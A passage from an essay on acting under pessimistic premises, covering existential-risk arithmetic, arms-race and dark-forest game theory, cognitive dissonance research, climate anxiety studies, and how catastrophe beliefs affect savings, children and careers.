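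A plan can also do harm in the worlds that the planner has assumed away. Suppose the official's effort still adds five points to the chance of survival in the contested world, but lowers it by one point in the safe world, perhaps because her secret research on diseases shows others how to make one. The overall effect is

10% × 5 − 60% × 1 = −0.1 points

One of Ladish's readers argued that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless followers could outweigh many sensible ones. Ladish answered that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The example is not very reassuring, because the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

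The official can guard against these mistakes by writing down each assumption with its probability, multiplying the probabilities as the list grows, and checking what her plan would do if the assumptions were false. She should check the safe world most carefully, because it is so likely that even a slight harm there counts heavily.

### Does a higher risk make prevention more valuable?

People who want more spending on humanity's survival often stress how great the danger is. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that a higher risk may do nothing for their case, or even weaken it. He starts from a simple model that he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Humanity gains a value v from each century it survives and faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The expected value of the future is then

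v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999v.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and later risks stay the same. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The value of the cut is therefore

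fr × v/r = fv

Halving the risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and the centuries that survival makes possible are worth 5v, so the cut is worth 0.5v. Halving a 2% risk adds only one point, but those centuries are worth 50v, so the cut is also worth 0.5v. Removing one percentage point of risk, however, is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%, so a higher risk makes the same reduction less valuable.

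These results depend on counting the distant future. For someone who cares only about the present century, the first cut is worth frv, which rises with the risk. A government that wants to protect people alive today can therefore still treat a high risk as a reason to act. Thorstad accepts that some precautions may be worth their cost for the sake of present people alone. He disputes the claim that prevention is astronomically valuable because of the centuries to come.

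He also tries more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut is worth 50v when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.5v when it is 20%. If instead the 10% cut lasts for ever, it is worth five-ninths of v at a risk of 20%.

The most promising escape is to suppose that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to prevent this. Suppose the high risk r lasts for N centuries and then falls permanently to a much lower risk q. Cutting this century's risk by f is then worth

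fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − q)/q

The first part is always less than fv, so a very large value has to come from the second, which represents a better chance of reaching the safe period. For a 10% cut when the present risk is 20% per century, Thorstad's results include these:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
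|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

He compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. Either can expect a long and happy life if she survives that period. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the days she has.

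The formula also shows when a higher risk makes prevention more valuable. Its second part is largest when r equals 1/N. If the danger will last two centuries, the value of a given proportional cut rises with the risk until the risk reaches 50% per century. If the danger will last ten centuries, the value peaks at a risk of 10% per century. Prevention is worth most when the danger is serious but people still have a fair chance of surviving it, much as in the contested world.

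Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon enough. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they give too little detail about how this would reduce the risk so sharply. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. His model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas most pessimists blame technology, and it assumes that societies allocate their resources well. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural causes and 1 in 6 overall. A few colonists on Mars would be little protection against a hostile AI system or an engineered disease.

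He sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every later risk. This is a serious gap, because if one transition to advanced AI settled humanity's future, N would be 1 and a higher risk would always make prevention more valuable. But one transition may not settle it. Cappelen and colleagues argue that new abilities will sometimes outpace existing safeguards, and that researchers who have made one system safe will be tempted to build a more powerful one.

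Someone who shares these doubts may still have reason to act on the time of perils. Suppose this requires the danger to end within two centuries, the later risk to fall to 0.1%, and the risk to stay there. If these conditions are independent and each is 40% likely, there is a 6.4% chance that all three hold. If they do, a 10% cut in risk is worth 16v, so this possibility adds about 1v to the cut's expected value. That is ten times what the cut would be worth if the danger never ended. But she must also include bad possibilities, such as a civilisation that survives for just as long in misery. If that future were as bad as the safe one is good, and equally likely, it would cancel the 1v.

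## What happens when each side assumes the worst of the other?

The arithmetic so far mostly rests on the assumption that a precaution does not affect whether the feared hypothesis is true. This is right for house fires and strangelets, and for asteroids, whose paths do not depend on how many telescopes people build. The assumption often fails when the danger is another agent, who can see or guess at the precaution and respond. For example, a rival government's plans may well depend on how many missiles its neighbour builds.

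Suppose two countries could each cripple the other in a surprise attack. Each must decide whether to strike without knowing what the other has decided.

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 each | A loses 100, B loses 10 |
| A strikes | A loses 10, B loses 100 | 40 lost by each |

Neither country wants a war, since even a successful surprise attack leaves the attacker worse off than peace. If q is A's credence that B will strike, A expects to lose 100q by holding back and 10(1 − q) + 40q by striking. Striking is the better choice when

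100q > 10 + 30q, or q > 1/7

Suppose each government thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will strike. The expected loss is then 1 unit from holding back and 10.3 from striking, so both hold back. But if each adopts the conditional policy of acting as though the other will strike, it expects to lose 40 units by striking and 100 by holding back, so both strike, even though each still thinks the chance is 1%.

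Worst-case rules give the same result. Under maximin, each government strikes because the most it can lose is 40 if it strikes and 100 if it doesn't. Minimax regret also favours striking, and so does maxmin expected utility if the range of admitted probabilities extends above one in seven. Two governments that are too cautious about each other therefore start the war they feared, whereas a householder who is too cautious about fire only wastes an insurance premium.

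Both sides can end up striking even if only one of them, A, assumes the worst. A's choice on the day can't affect what B has already decided, but B may learn of A's policy, or work it out by asking what a frightened government would do. Once B's credence that A will strike passes one in seven, B should strike too, even if it only maximises expected value.

### The burglar downstairs

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether fear alone could produce this result between rational players. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to, and so on. Schelling wanted to know whether these layers of suspicion could multiply a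 small initial chance of attack.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives each player a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If both chances are low enough, neither player has a reason to attack deliberately, and each can see that the other has none. If either chance is too high, both attack. In the game above, a 10% chance of a mistaken strike on each side gives neither government a reason to strike, because both can see that 10% is below the threshold of one in seven. If B's chance were 20%, A should strike first, and B, foreseeing this, should strike too.

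Calculation alone can't produce a gradual spiral. The burglar and the householder might also make each other nervous, and nervous people are more likely to shoot. Governments can produce the same effect with a warning system. A government that fears an attack will tell its radar crews to react to weaker evidence, so they miss fewer real attacks but mistake more seagulls for bombers. The added false alarms make that government more dangerous to its rival, which then lowers its own standard of evidence.

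Whether peace holds can depend on how strongly each side reacts to the danger it sees in the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that each side starts with a 4% chance of striking by mistake, and that this chance rises by 0.6 percentage points for every point of danger it sees in the other. The chance settles at 4% / (1 − 0.6), or 10%, and the peace holds. If it rises by 0.8 points instead, the chance passes one in seven after five rounds of adjustment, and both sides then have a reason to strike on purpose.

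Schelling concluded that a country may gain by paying for its enemy's warning system, if a better one means fewer false alarms, or by visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

### Precautions that frighten the neighbours

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), explains why governments get into this position even when all of them are content with what they have. A person who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Governments have fewer options like this, because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. He gives the example of Britain's navy, which protected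 British shipping but could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. Before the First World War, the British saw Germany's new fleet as a threat but often overlooked that their own had long been a threat to Germany.

Jervis thought the dilemma depends most on how much a country would lose if it held back and the other side attacked. If the victim of a surprise attack in the game lost 60 units instead of 100, striking would be better only at a credence above one in three. If it lost 40, the same as in a war where both sides strike, holding back would be better at any credence short of certainty. This is the case for putting nuclear missiles in submarines, where a first strike can't destroy them, so the country can wait to see what the other side does.

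He also found an example of officials planning on a pessimistic premise. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It worked through what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It left out the case in which neither built, which would have left both countries as secure as if both had, without the expense. The officer responsible need not have believed that Russia would build, because leaving out the peaceful case was enough to bias the analysis.

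### How a 1% chance can make an arms race certain

Schelling's players know each other's chances of attacking. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, removed that knowledge and got a much more alarming result. In their model, two countries decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Building costs a country c. A country that arms alone gains μ, and one that stays unarmed while the other arms loses d. Each knows its own cost but not the other's. If a country thinks the other will build with probability p, it should build when

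c < (1 − p) × μ + p × d

A country is called hostile if its cost is below μ, because it then builds no matter what it expects the other to do. Suppose d is 100, μ is 1, and a country's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 80. The chance that a given country is hostile is then 1 in 80, or 1.25%.

But each country can work out that the other will build with a probability of at least 1.25%, so it should build if its own cost is below about 2.2, as 2.8% of possible costs are. Since the other country can reason in the same way, the probability is at least 2.8%, which makes building worthwhile at a cost of up to 3.8. The probability rises to 4.7%, then 7.1%, then 10%, and reaches 100% after fourteen rounds. Both countries build, even though each is almost certain that the other isn't hostile and both would have been better off if neither had built.

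Baliga and Sjöström proved that this happens, however rare hostile countries are, if the costs meet what they call the multiplier condition. Let F(c) be the probability that a country's cost is c or less. The condition is

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c

This result holds when there are enough moderately tough countries to link the hostile ones to the peaceful ones. Suppose the 1.25% chance of a hostile country stayed the same, but every other country had a cost of at least 40. A country with a cost of 40 would build only if it put the chance of the other building at about 39% or more, so the 1.25% chance of facing a hostile country wouldn't be enough to make it build. Both countries could then stay unarmed, though an arms race would still be possible if each expected one.

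The theorem also requires that the two countries' costs be independent and that every country prefer arming to facing an armed rival without weapons. Both countries must know how likely each cost is, but they must be uncertain about each other, because the chain never starts if everyone knows what one of them wants. They must also follow the reasoning to the end. A cabinet that stopped after three rounds would put the probability at about 7%, and most countries in the example would not arm at that figure.

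In the theorem, each country comes to believe, correctly, that the other will arm. Governments that start by assuming the worst reach the same belief in one step, without needing the chain of reasoning or the multiplier condition.

### When talking helps

Two peaceful countries have trouble reassuring each other because every country, even a hostile one, wants the other to stay unarmed and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can still work. In their solution, the moderately tough countries, which care most about matching what the other does, say they are hawks. Peaceful countries say they are doves, and the toughest countries falsely say the same. If both countries say they are hawks, neither arms. If one says it is a hawk and the other says it is a dove, both arm. If both say they are doves, neither is moderately tough, which breaks the chain linking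 hostile countries to peaceful ones and lets peaceful countries safely stay unarmed.

If hostile countries are rare enough, talk brings the chance of an arms race close to zero. Peaceful countries will occasionally trust a liar, as Britain did when it signed a naval agreement with Hitler in 1935. Talk does not help if the gains from striking first are so large that a country would attack even a neighbour it knew to be peaceful, or if the danger comes from faulty warning systems. It also fails if both sides ignore it, and a government with a fixed policy of assuming an attack will ignore it because no message can change that assumption.

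### The dark forest

In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), civilisations everywhere hide from one another like armed hunters among trees. Each wants above all to survive, and they compete for a limited amount of matter. None can be sure of another's intentions, and a primitive civilisation may become dangerous before news of it reaches the others. A civilisation that detects another should therefore keep quiet or destroy it. The dark forest hypothesis is that this is why astronomers have not heard from any other civilisation.

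Besides being hard to test, the hypothesis is a weak explanation of the silence. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that any mechanism of this kind would have to be extremely reliable. If 99% of 10,000 civilisations in the galaxy hid, there would still be a hundred to find. The paper also argues that, given how little we know about the origins of life and intelligence, it would not be very surprising if humanity were alone.

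The hypothesis could still be right about what civilisations would do if they met. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, think contact could end in mutual destruction. People learn an unknown language by watching how its speakers use it, which they can't do by exchanging signals over light years. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that without real communication, each side may make the choice that is safer when it can't predict the other. In the game above, that choice is to strike, because at even odds the expected loss is 25 units for striking and 50 for holding back. The roundabout solution for arms races would not work either, because each side would need to understand whether the other has called itself a hawk or a dove.

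Jebari later co-wrote a reply, *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024), which argues that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many more, and therefore that something may be stopping them from attacking. It adds that two sides would avoid the trap if each assumed that the other was unlikely to attack. This is correct, and it also holds in the two-country game, but it is harder to say whether both sides would make that assumption. Humanity's survival might show that something restrains other civilisations, or only that none of them has noticed us.

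Unseen civilisations also weaken the case for a first strike. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of the choice and found that ten assumed a known set of players. In one of his examples, a civilisation has located an aggressor that will certainly keep attacking it. If nobody else is involved, striking gives it an average of 2.63 periods of survival out of three, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. That is an advantage of about 0.72 periods. But an unseen third party might punish the strike, or might have destroyed the aggressor anyway and then helped its victim, and this could make striking worse by nearly 0.9 periods. Striking is sure to remain the better choice only if the chance that a third party acts is at most

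0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or about 44.5%

Over two hundred further periods, the limit falls to 3.9%. Above the limit, whether the civilisation should strike depends on what it believes unseen parties would do. Dam doesn't conclude that it should refrain, and he describes a case in which a strike helps because it attracts a weak attacker whose presence leads a stronger one to look elsewhere. But his result means that nobody can justify a first strike from facts about the target alone, which is how the argument in the novel proceeds.

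### Should anyone send a message?

Some astronomers want to send messages to other stars as well as listen for signals. Besides Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, opponents have included the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned against contact in 2010, and the science-fiction writer David Brin, who wants a wide public discussion first. The best-known defender is Douglas Vakoch, who runs METI International, which was set up to send such messages. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he said that the first radio search, in 1960, covered two stars for about 140 hours, so an early failure to hear anything was hardly evidence of hostility.

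People who defend sending messages usually argue that it is too late to hide, because a civilisation able to cross interstellar space could presumably detect the radio and radar signals that Earth already leaks. But Centauri Dreams' *Exploring the Contact Paradox* (2020) reports that this leakage is much harder to detect than astronomers once thought. If so, a powerful signal aimed at one star could reveal our existence to inhabitants who would otherwise have missed it, and there is still some value in not sending one.

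Declining to send a message also sacrifices little. A reply from a star fifty light years away would arrive a century after the message was sent, so waiting ten years to decide delays any benefit only slightly. Waiting also keeps the choice open, because a message can't be recalled once it is sent. Silence is a precaution that gives no other civilisation a reason to feel threatened. A first strike, by contrast, might kill billions of peaceful beings, expose the attacker to anyone watching, and give any survivors a reason to retaliate.

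Complete silence would require people to switch off the radars that guide aircraft and track asteroids. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, says in National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?* that nobody has considered this and that it's "just not gonna happen."

Permanent silence would also give up any benefits of contact, which could include help with other dangers. In The Planetary Society's *The policy implications of active SETI* (2023), the astronomer Jacob Haqq-Misra argues that nobody can know in advance whether contact would be good or bad. That makes it hard to defend a permanent ban by pointing to the worst outcome. The case for waiting is better, because a civilisation that waits can still send a message later, but it can't take one back. If every civilisation listened and waited forever, though, none would hear anything, even if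 none was hostile.

The law essay *Game Theory in Space* proposes making the dark forest hypothesis an assumption behind future space law, while calling it "neither fact nor law". Humanity as a whole would then be accepting the hypothesis without believing it. The danger would depend on what the law required. A rule against broadcasting would be harmless even if the galaxy were empty or friendly, but a rule authorising attacks on any civilisation we found would make humanity one of the hostile civilisations that the hypothesis describes.

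### When a pessimistic premise makes itself true

A precaution based on a pessimistic premise can affect another agent only if that agent detects it or predicts the policy behind it. To make the premise come true, the precaution must also threaten the other agent, or appear to, and that agent must respond by doing what the pessimist feared. This last condition often fails. A potential attacker may back down when it sees a well-defended border, which makes the premise less likely to be true. The other agent may also be too weak to respond in kind, as Iraq was in 2003.

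Where the conditions do hold, the usual break-even probability is wrong. Let q₀ be the chance that the other country strikes if it knows we will hold back, and q₁ the chance that it strikes if it knows we plan to strike. In the two-country game, a policy of striking is better only when

100q₀ > 10 + 30q₁

If the other country doesn't respond to our policy, q₀ and q₁ are equal and the threshold is one in seven, as before. If it is certain to strike once it learns of our policy, q₁ is 1 and q₀ has to exceed 40%. In that second case, a government with a credence of 20% in an unprovoked attack would make a serious mistake if it assumed its rival wouldn't respond, because it would strike when it shouldn't.

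The feedback is strongest when a surprise attack would be ruinous and neither side has time to check what the other is doing. It is weaker when both could survive a first strike, or when they can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Neither government will learn of its mistake from the war, because each can point to an attack that the other did launch, and neither can find out what would have happened if it had held back.

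## What does such a policy do to the people who live by it?

Acting on a pessimistic premise can also change what a person believes, even when the threat is an asteroid that can't respond to anything she does. Pascal advised doubters to attend mass because he expected the practice to lead them to believe. Someone who prepares for a threat she considers 1% likely hopes that her preparations won't change that estimate. If stocking the cellar gradually raises it to 5%, she will start paying for precautions that her evidence doesn't justify.

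When a hypothesis is untestable, no observation will correct this drift, but the drift is easier to notice because only a new argument should raise her credence. If she writes down her credence and her reasons at the start, she can check them a few years later. If her credence has risen and her reasons are the same, her own behaviour is the likely cause.

### Does acting lead to believing?

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in the 1950s that people feel uncomfortable when things they know about themselves don't fit together, and that they try to make them fit. He called the discomfort cognitive dissonance. A person who has acted against her opinion and can't undo the act may change the opinion instead.

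Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had students spend an hour on a boring task, then paid some $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that it had been fun. Another interviewer then asked for the students' real opinions. On a scale from −5 to 5, students who had told no lie rated the task at −0.45, those paid $20 at −0.05, and those paid $1 at 1.35. Festinger (1962), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, explained that $20 was reason enough to lie, so the better-paid students had less need to change their minds. He also described an experiment by Arthur Cohen, who paid people between 50 cents and $10 to write essays against their own views. The less they were paid, the more their views moved towards what they had written.

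If Festinger was right, having a good reason to act on a premise protects people from coming to believe it. A householder who buys insurance has nothing to reconcile, because insurance makes sense even if she expects no fire. If she puts her furniture into storage because a fire would ruin her, she has a good enough reason to do it without believing a fire is coming, just as the $20 gave the students a good enough reason to say something they didn't believe. She would be more likely to start believing in the fire if she did it mainly to please her friends and could give herself no better reason.

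In the study closest to this question, Ruby Yaryan and Festinger (1961) told students that only some of them would have to take a test, and had one group prepare for it much harder than another. The students who prepared harder thought they were more likely to have to take it. Stocking a cellar for a catastrophe might likewise make the catastrophe seem more likely, but this is one old experiment from a field whose best-known result has since been called into question.

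Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the essay experiment with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At most of the universities, two groups wrote arguments for raising tuition fees, which nearly all students oppose. Experimenters reminded one of these groups that they were free to refuse, and told the other to begin. Like the small payment, the freedom to refuse leaves the writer without an excuse. A third group wrote about other policies.

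| | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Average change since an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, free to refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for it, told to begin | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The students who felt free to refuse did not change their minds more than those under instruction, although they were expected to. Arguing for the fee rise made students slightly more favourable to it than writing about something else did, by about half a point, but they still opposed it strongly. The students who felt most uncomfortable while writing also ended up less favourable than the others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discomfort drives the change. The students who argued for the rise may just have persuaded themselves a little by thinking of arguments.

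Some defenders of the theory replied that the students who were told to begin still rated their freedom at about the middle of the scale, so they may have felt dissonance too. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered that participants in that group had reported even more freedom in nine earlier studies that still found the expected effect. They agreed that one failed replication doesn't refute the theory. But they listed about a hundred earlier experiments of this kind, most with fewer than 25 people in each condition, compared with more than 1,200 in theirs.

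The replication suggests that a single act is unlikely to produce the kind of conversion Pascal hoped for, but it can't rule out a slow drift in belief. The students wrote for at most five minutes and gave their opinions straight afterwards, and those opinions were about fees, not about how likely a future event was. Self-persuasion could also matter more for someone who reasons from a catastrophe hypothesis every day, since she keeps finding new considerations that fit it. I expect her belief to drift somewhat, but these experiments don't show whether it would go from 1% to 1.1% or to 10%.

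Festinger's most famous evidence came from people who had arranged their lives around a catastrophe. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger and two colleagues reported that when neither came, the group believed more firmly than before and began to look for converts. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed archives to show this was false. The group had been looking for converts well before the date, and afterwards Martin recanted and the group broke up. One of the researchers had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted to having "precipitated" the climax.

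Martin's followers believed the prophecy from the start, so their case can't show whether action produces belief. It does show that people don't always keep a belief after it has plainly failed, even when they have committed heavily to it. One leading member had already lost his job at a university health centre for trying to convert patients. But an untestable hypothesis has no date, like 21 December for Martin's group, on which it can plainly fail. That is another reason to set a date in advance for reconsidering it.

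### Dread and its causes

A person can think the premise unlikely and still find it miserable to live with. Most of the evidence on this concerns climate change. Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government*. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried, 75% found the future frightening, and 45% thought their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives. *Hope and Fear*, a study of older adolescents in California, cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of young American adults reported such harm.

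These percentages are hard to interpret as a measure of suffering. The published *Poll Questions* show that respondents rated how worried they were that climate change "threatens people and the planet". Someone who sleeps soundly could answer "extremely" because she thinks the threat is serious. The question about daily life is more informative, but it relies on people to identify the cause of their own troubles, and a student who can't concentrate because of depression or a bad term may blame the climate. The scoping review *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults* reports that researchers use terms such as climate anxiety, worry and distress inconsistently, so figures from different studies often can't be compared.

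In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, Gordon, Bower and colleagues (2026) sought better evidence of causation by following 323 people, mostly aged about 20, for a year from 2020. Those with more climate distress at the start tended to have rising symptoms of depression and stress. They showed no such trend in anxiety, sleep or drinking, and their drug use fell.

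This is better evidence than a single survey, but it leaves much open. The distress scale asks whether climate change makes people feel depressed, hopeless or stressed, among other things, so it partly measures the same moods as the outcomes. People who were already depressed, or who were neither working nor studying, reported more distress from the beginning. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their causal reading rests on the untestable assumption that they have left out nothing important, such as political views or exposure to the news. Their subjects had also just lived through Australia's worst bushfire season and the start of the pandemic. Some of what they felt was a response to damage they had seen, whereas a person worried about strangelets has seen no damage from them.

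Research on fear of nuclear war left the same uncertainty about cause. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than fifty studies and found that nuclear anxiety was associated with low self-esteem, drug use and a feeling of having little support. The anxiety might contribute to these problems, or people who already have them might fix on the largest threat they hear about. The nuclear studies may be a better guide than the climate ones to people who are afraid of AI, because they too fear something sudden that they have never experienced and can do little about.

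These people all worried about dangers that most of them thought were real. Someone who plans around a disaster she thinks very unlikely might feel less dread than they do, since she doesn't expect it to happen. She might also feel more dread than her neighbours, because she has to keep thinking about it. Soter predicts that this kind of effort has negative psychological effects, but we can't tell from the surveys how large they are.

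### When worry helps

Worry is sometimes useful. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* describes a trial of a short video. Its introduction reports that intense anxiety can lead to "eco-paralysis", but that climate anxiety more often goes with taking action, especially when people also have hope and ways of coping. Here too the cause could run the other way, because someone who joins a campaign hears more bad news and meets more worried people.

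An old experiment on tetanus separates the two better. In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) gave people more or less frightening information about the disease, along with either a specific plan for getting vaccinated or only a general recommendation. Fear made people more favourable to vaccination and more likely to say they would get a shot. But the people who actually got one were mainly those with a plan, and their level of fear made no difference as long as they felt some.

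A tetanus shot takes an hour and works, but few people can name an equally definite step against nuclear war. *Scared stiff* (1986), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, told campaigners against nuclear weapons that their habit of describing the bombs' effects in detail had numbed many of the people they wanted to rouse. This was an argument about tactics, not an experimental finding, though it fits the tetanus result. More fear does little for people who are already frightened and have no clear action to take.

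Some people prepare better if they imagine failure. In 1986 the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described a strategy they called defensive pessimism. Before an exam or a speech, a defensive pessimist sets her expectations low and goes through everything that could go wrong, even though she has usually done well. She comes close to acting on a premise she has little reason to believe.

Spencer and Norem tested the strategy in 1996 by having people throw darts. Beforehand, some imagined making mistakes and recovering from them, some imagined a perfect performance, and some relaxed. Defensive pessimists threw best after imagining mistakes, while people who normally kept worries out of their minds did best after relaxing. Making everyone imagine disaster would therefore help some people and hinder others.

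Imagining what could go wrong helps by turning a vague fear into a list of things to check, and the worry ends once the feared event, such as an exam, has passed. A laboratory manager who imagines how a virus might escape can use this method because she can fix the door seals. Someone who pictures the end of humanity every morning for thirty years has few things to check and no event after which the worry ends. If she has already checked everything she can affect, more imagining probably won't make her better prepared.

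### Knowing without believing

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy had almost the opposite worry. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he argued that people often know a catastrophe is coming but fail to act because they don't believe what they know. He cited the philosopher Henri Bergson, to whom war had seemed both probable and impossible before it broke out in 1914.

Dupuy wanted people to think of the catastrophe as a fixed part of their future, so that it would seem real enough for them to prevent it. He drew on a story by Günther Anders in which Noah, tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, goes into mourning for the people who will drown the next day. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that the mourning will prove mistaken.

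If Dupuy is right, using the catastrophe as a premise without believing in it will change very little. Fiske's review seems at first to support him. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three, and by then about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor. Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war, and although 77% favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, most didn't sign petitions, write to their representatives or give money. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying and went on with her normal life.

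But Fiske also found no evidence that people expected their actions to make a difference. Fully believing in the coming war would have given a woman no more reason to write her letter if she thought it would change nothing. Some people in the studies were fatalists of this kind, who thought war was quite possible and impossible to prevent. Dupuy's remedy could make their position worse, because people who regard the future as fixed can easily take that as a reason to give up.

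The householder's insurance is a better answer to Dupuy. She doesn't believe there will be a fire and isn't frightened of one, but she pays every year because she knows exactly what to do, the cost is small and the company sends her a bill. People can act for decades on hypotheses they disbelieve if somebody has made the action routine. Dupuy's argument is more convincing for large sacrifices that people have to choose again each day. A person who thinks the fire has a probability of 0.002 is unlikely to keep living out of boxes for long.

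### Children, savings and careers

A catastrophe premise can do the most harm to the person who holds it by changing her private plans. Savings are the easiest case to calculate. Suppose someone has $100,000 to divide between spending now and spending in old age, earns no interest, and values a doubling of her spending equally whether she starts rich or poor. If her chance of reaching old age is s, she should save s / (1 + s) of the money, which is half if she is certain to reach it.

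| Credence that the world ends first | Amount to save |
|---|---|
| 0% | $50,000 |
| 10% | $47,400 |
| 50% | $33,300 |
| 90% | $9,100 |

A credence of 10% hardly changes her plans, and even at 50% she should save two-thirds of what she would otherwise save. The less she has saved, the more each dollar would matter if she lived to need it. Someone who is certain the end is coming saves nothing, and if she is wrong, she will be destitute in old age.

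A decision about children can't be divided up this way. In the ten-country survey, 39% of the young people said climate change made them hesitant to have children. Some may have feared for the child, others may have wanted to avoid adding another consumer, and many who hesitate at 20 will have children at 30. For a couple who fear extinction, waiting won't settle the question if the hypothesis is untestable. Their fertility will decline in the meantime, so if they keep waiting, they have in effect decided against having a child.

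A couple who think there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe during their child's youth also think there is a 95% chance that the child will grow up without one. They may still decide against having a child, especially if they think a short life would be a terrible thing to give someone. But they should weigh both possibilities. If they assume the world is ending, they ignore the more likely one.

Careers lie somewhere in between, because people can change them, but only with difficulty. A young doctor who thinks an engineered plague is unlikely may still have good reason to spend her working life on preventing one, if that is where her effort would do most good. But her salary and most of her friendships may come to depend on the hypothesis, which would give her a motive to keep finding it plausible. She can reduce this risk by learning skills that are useful elsewhere, such as epidemiology,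 which would let her work on influenza if she changed her mind about engineered plagues.

People who expect AI to end the world soon sometimes advise one another to do now whatever they would most regret having missed, but never to use up so much that they would be sorry to hear the world wasn't ending. A father who follows this advice takes his children on the journey they have always talked about, but he doesn't empty his pension to pay for it or let them drop out of school. He can check whether he has used up too much by imagining the announcement of a treaty that will give everyone thirty more years, and asking whether his first thought would be how to pay the rent.

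Almost nobody would be sorry that humanity had survived, so the rule has to be about the position people would be in afterward. It also can't forbid every loss, or it would rule out fire insurance. The sensible reading is that people should be able to recover from whatever they give up. The journey passes that test, but the empty pension fails it, as does a degree abandoned in its last year by someone who couldn't go back.

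The rule doesn't depend on how probable the end is, which is a weakness for people whose credence is very high. Someone who is 90% sure would save only $9,100 in the example, and after the treaty she would have little to live on in old age, though her decision was reasonable when she made it. For most people, I think ignoring the probability is an advantage. They will have missed some pleasures if the world ends, but if it doesn't, they will be glad they didn't stake everything on a credence that dread or habit may have inflated. Keeping her savings and profession also makes it easier for someone to change her mind, because giving them up would give her a reason to avoid hearing that she was wrong.

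## What does it cost a society, and how can the cost be limited?

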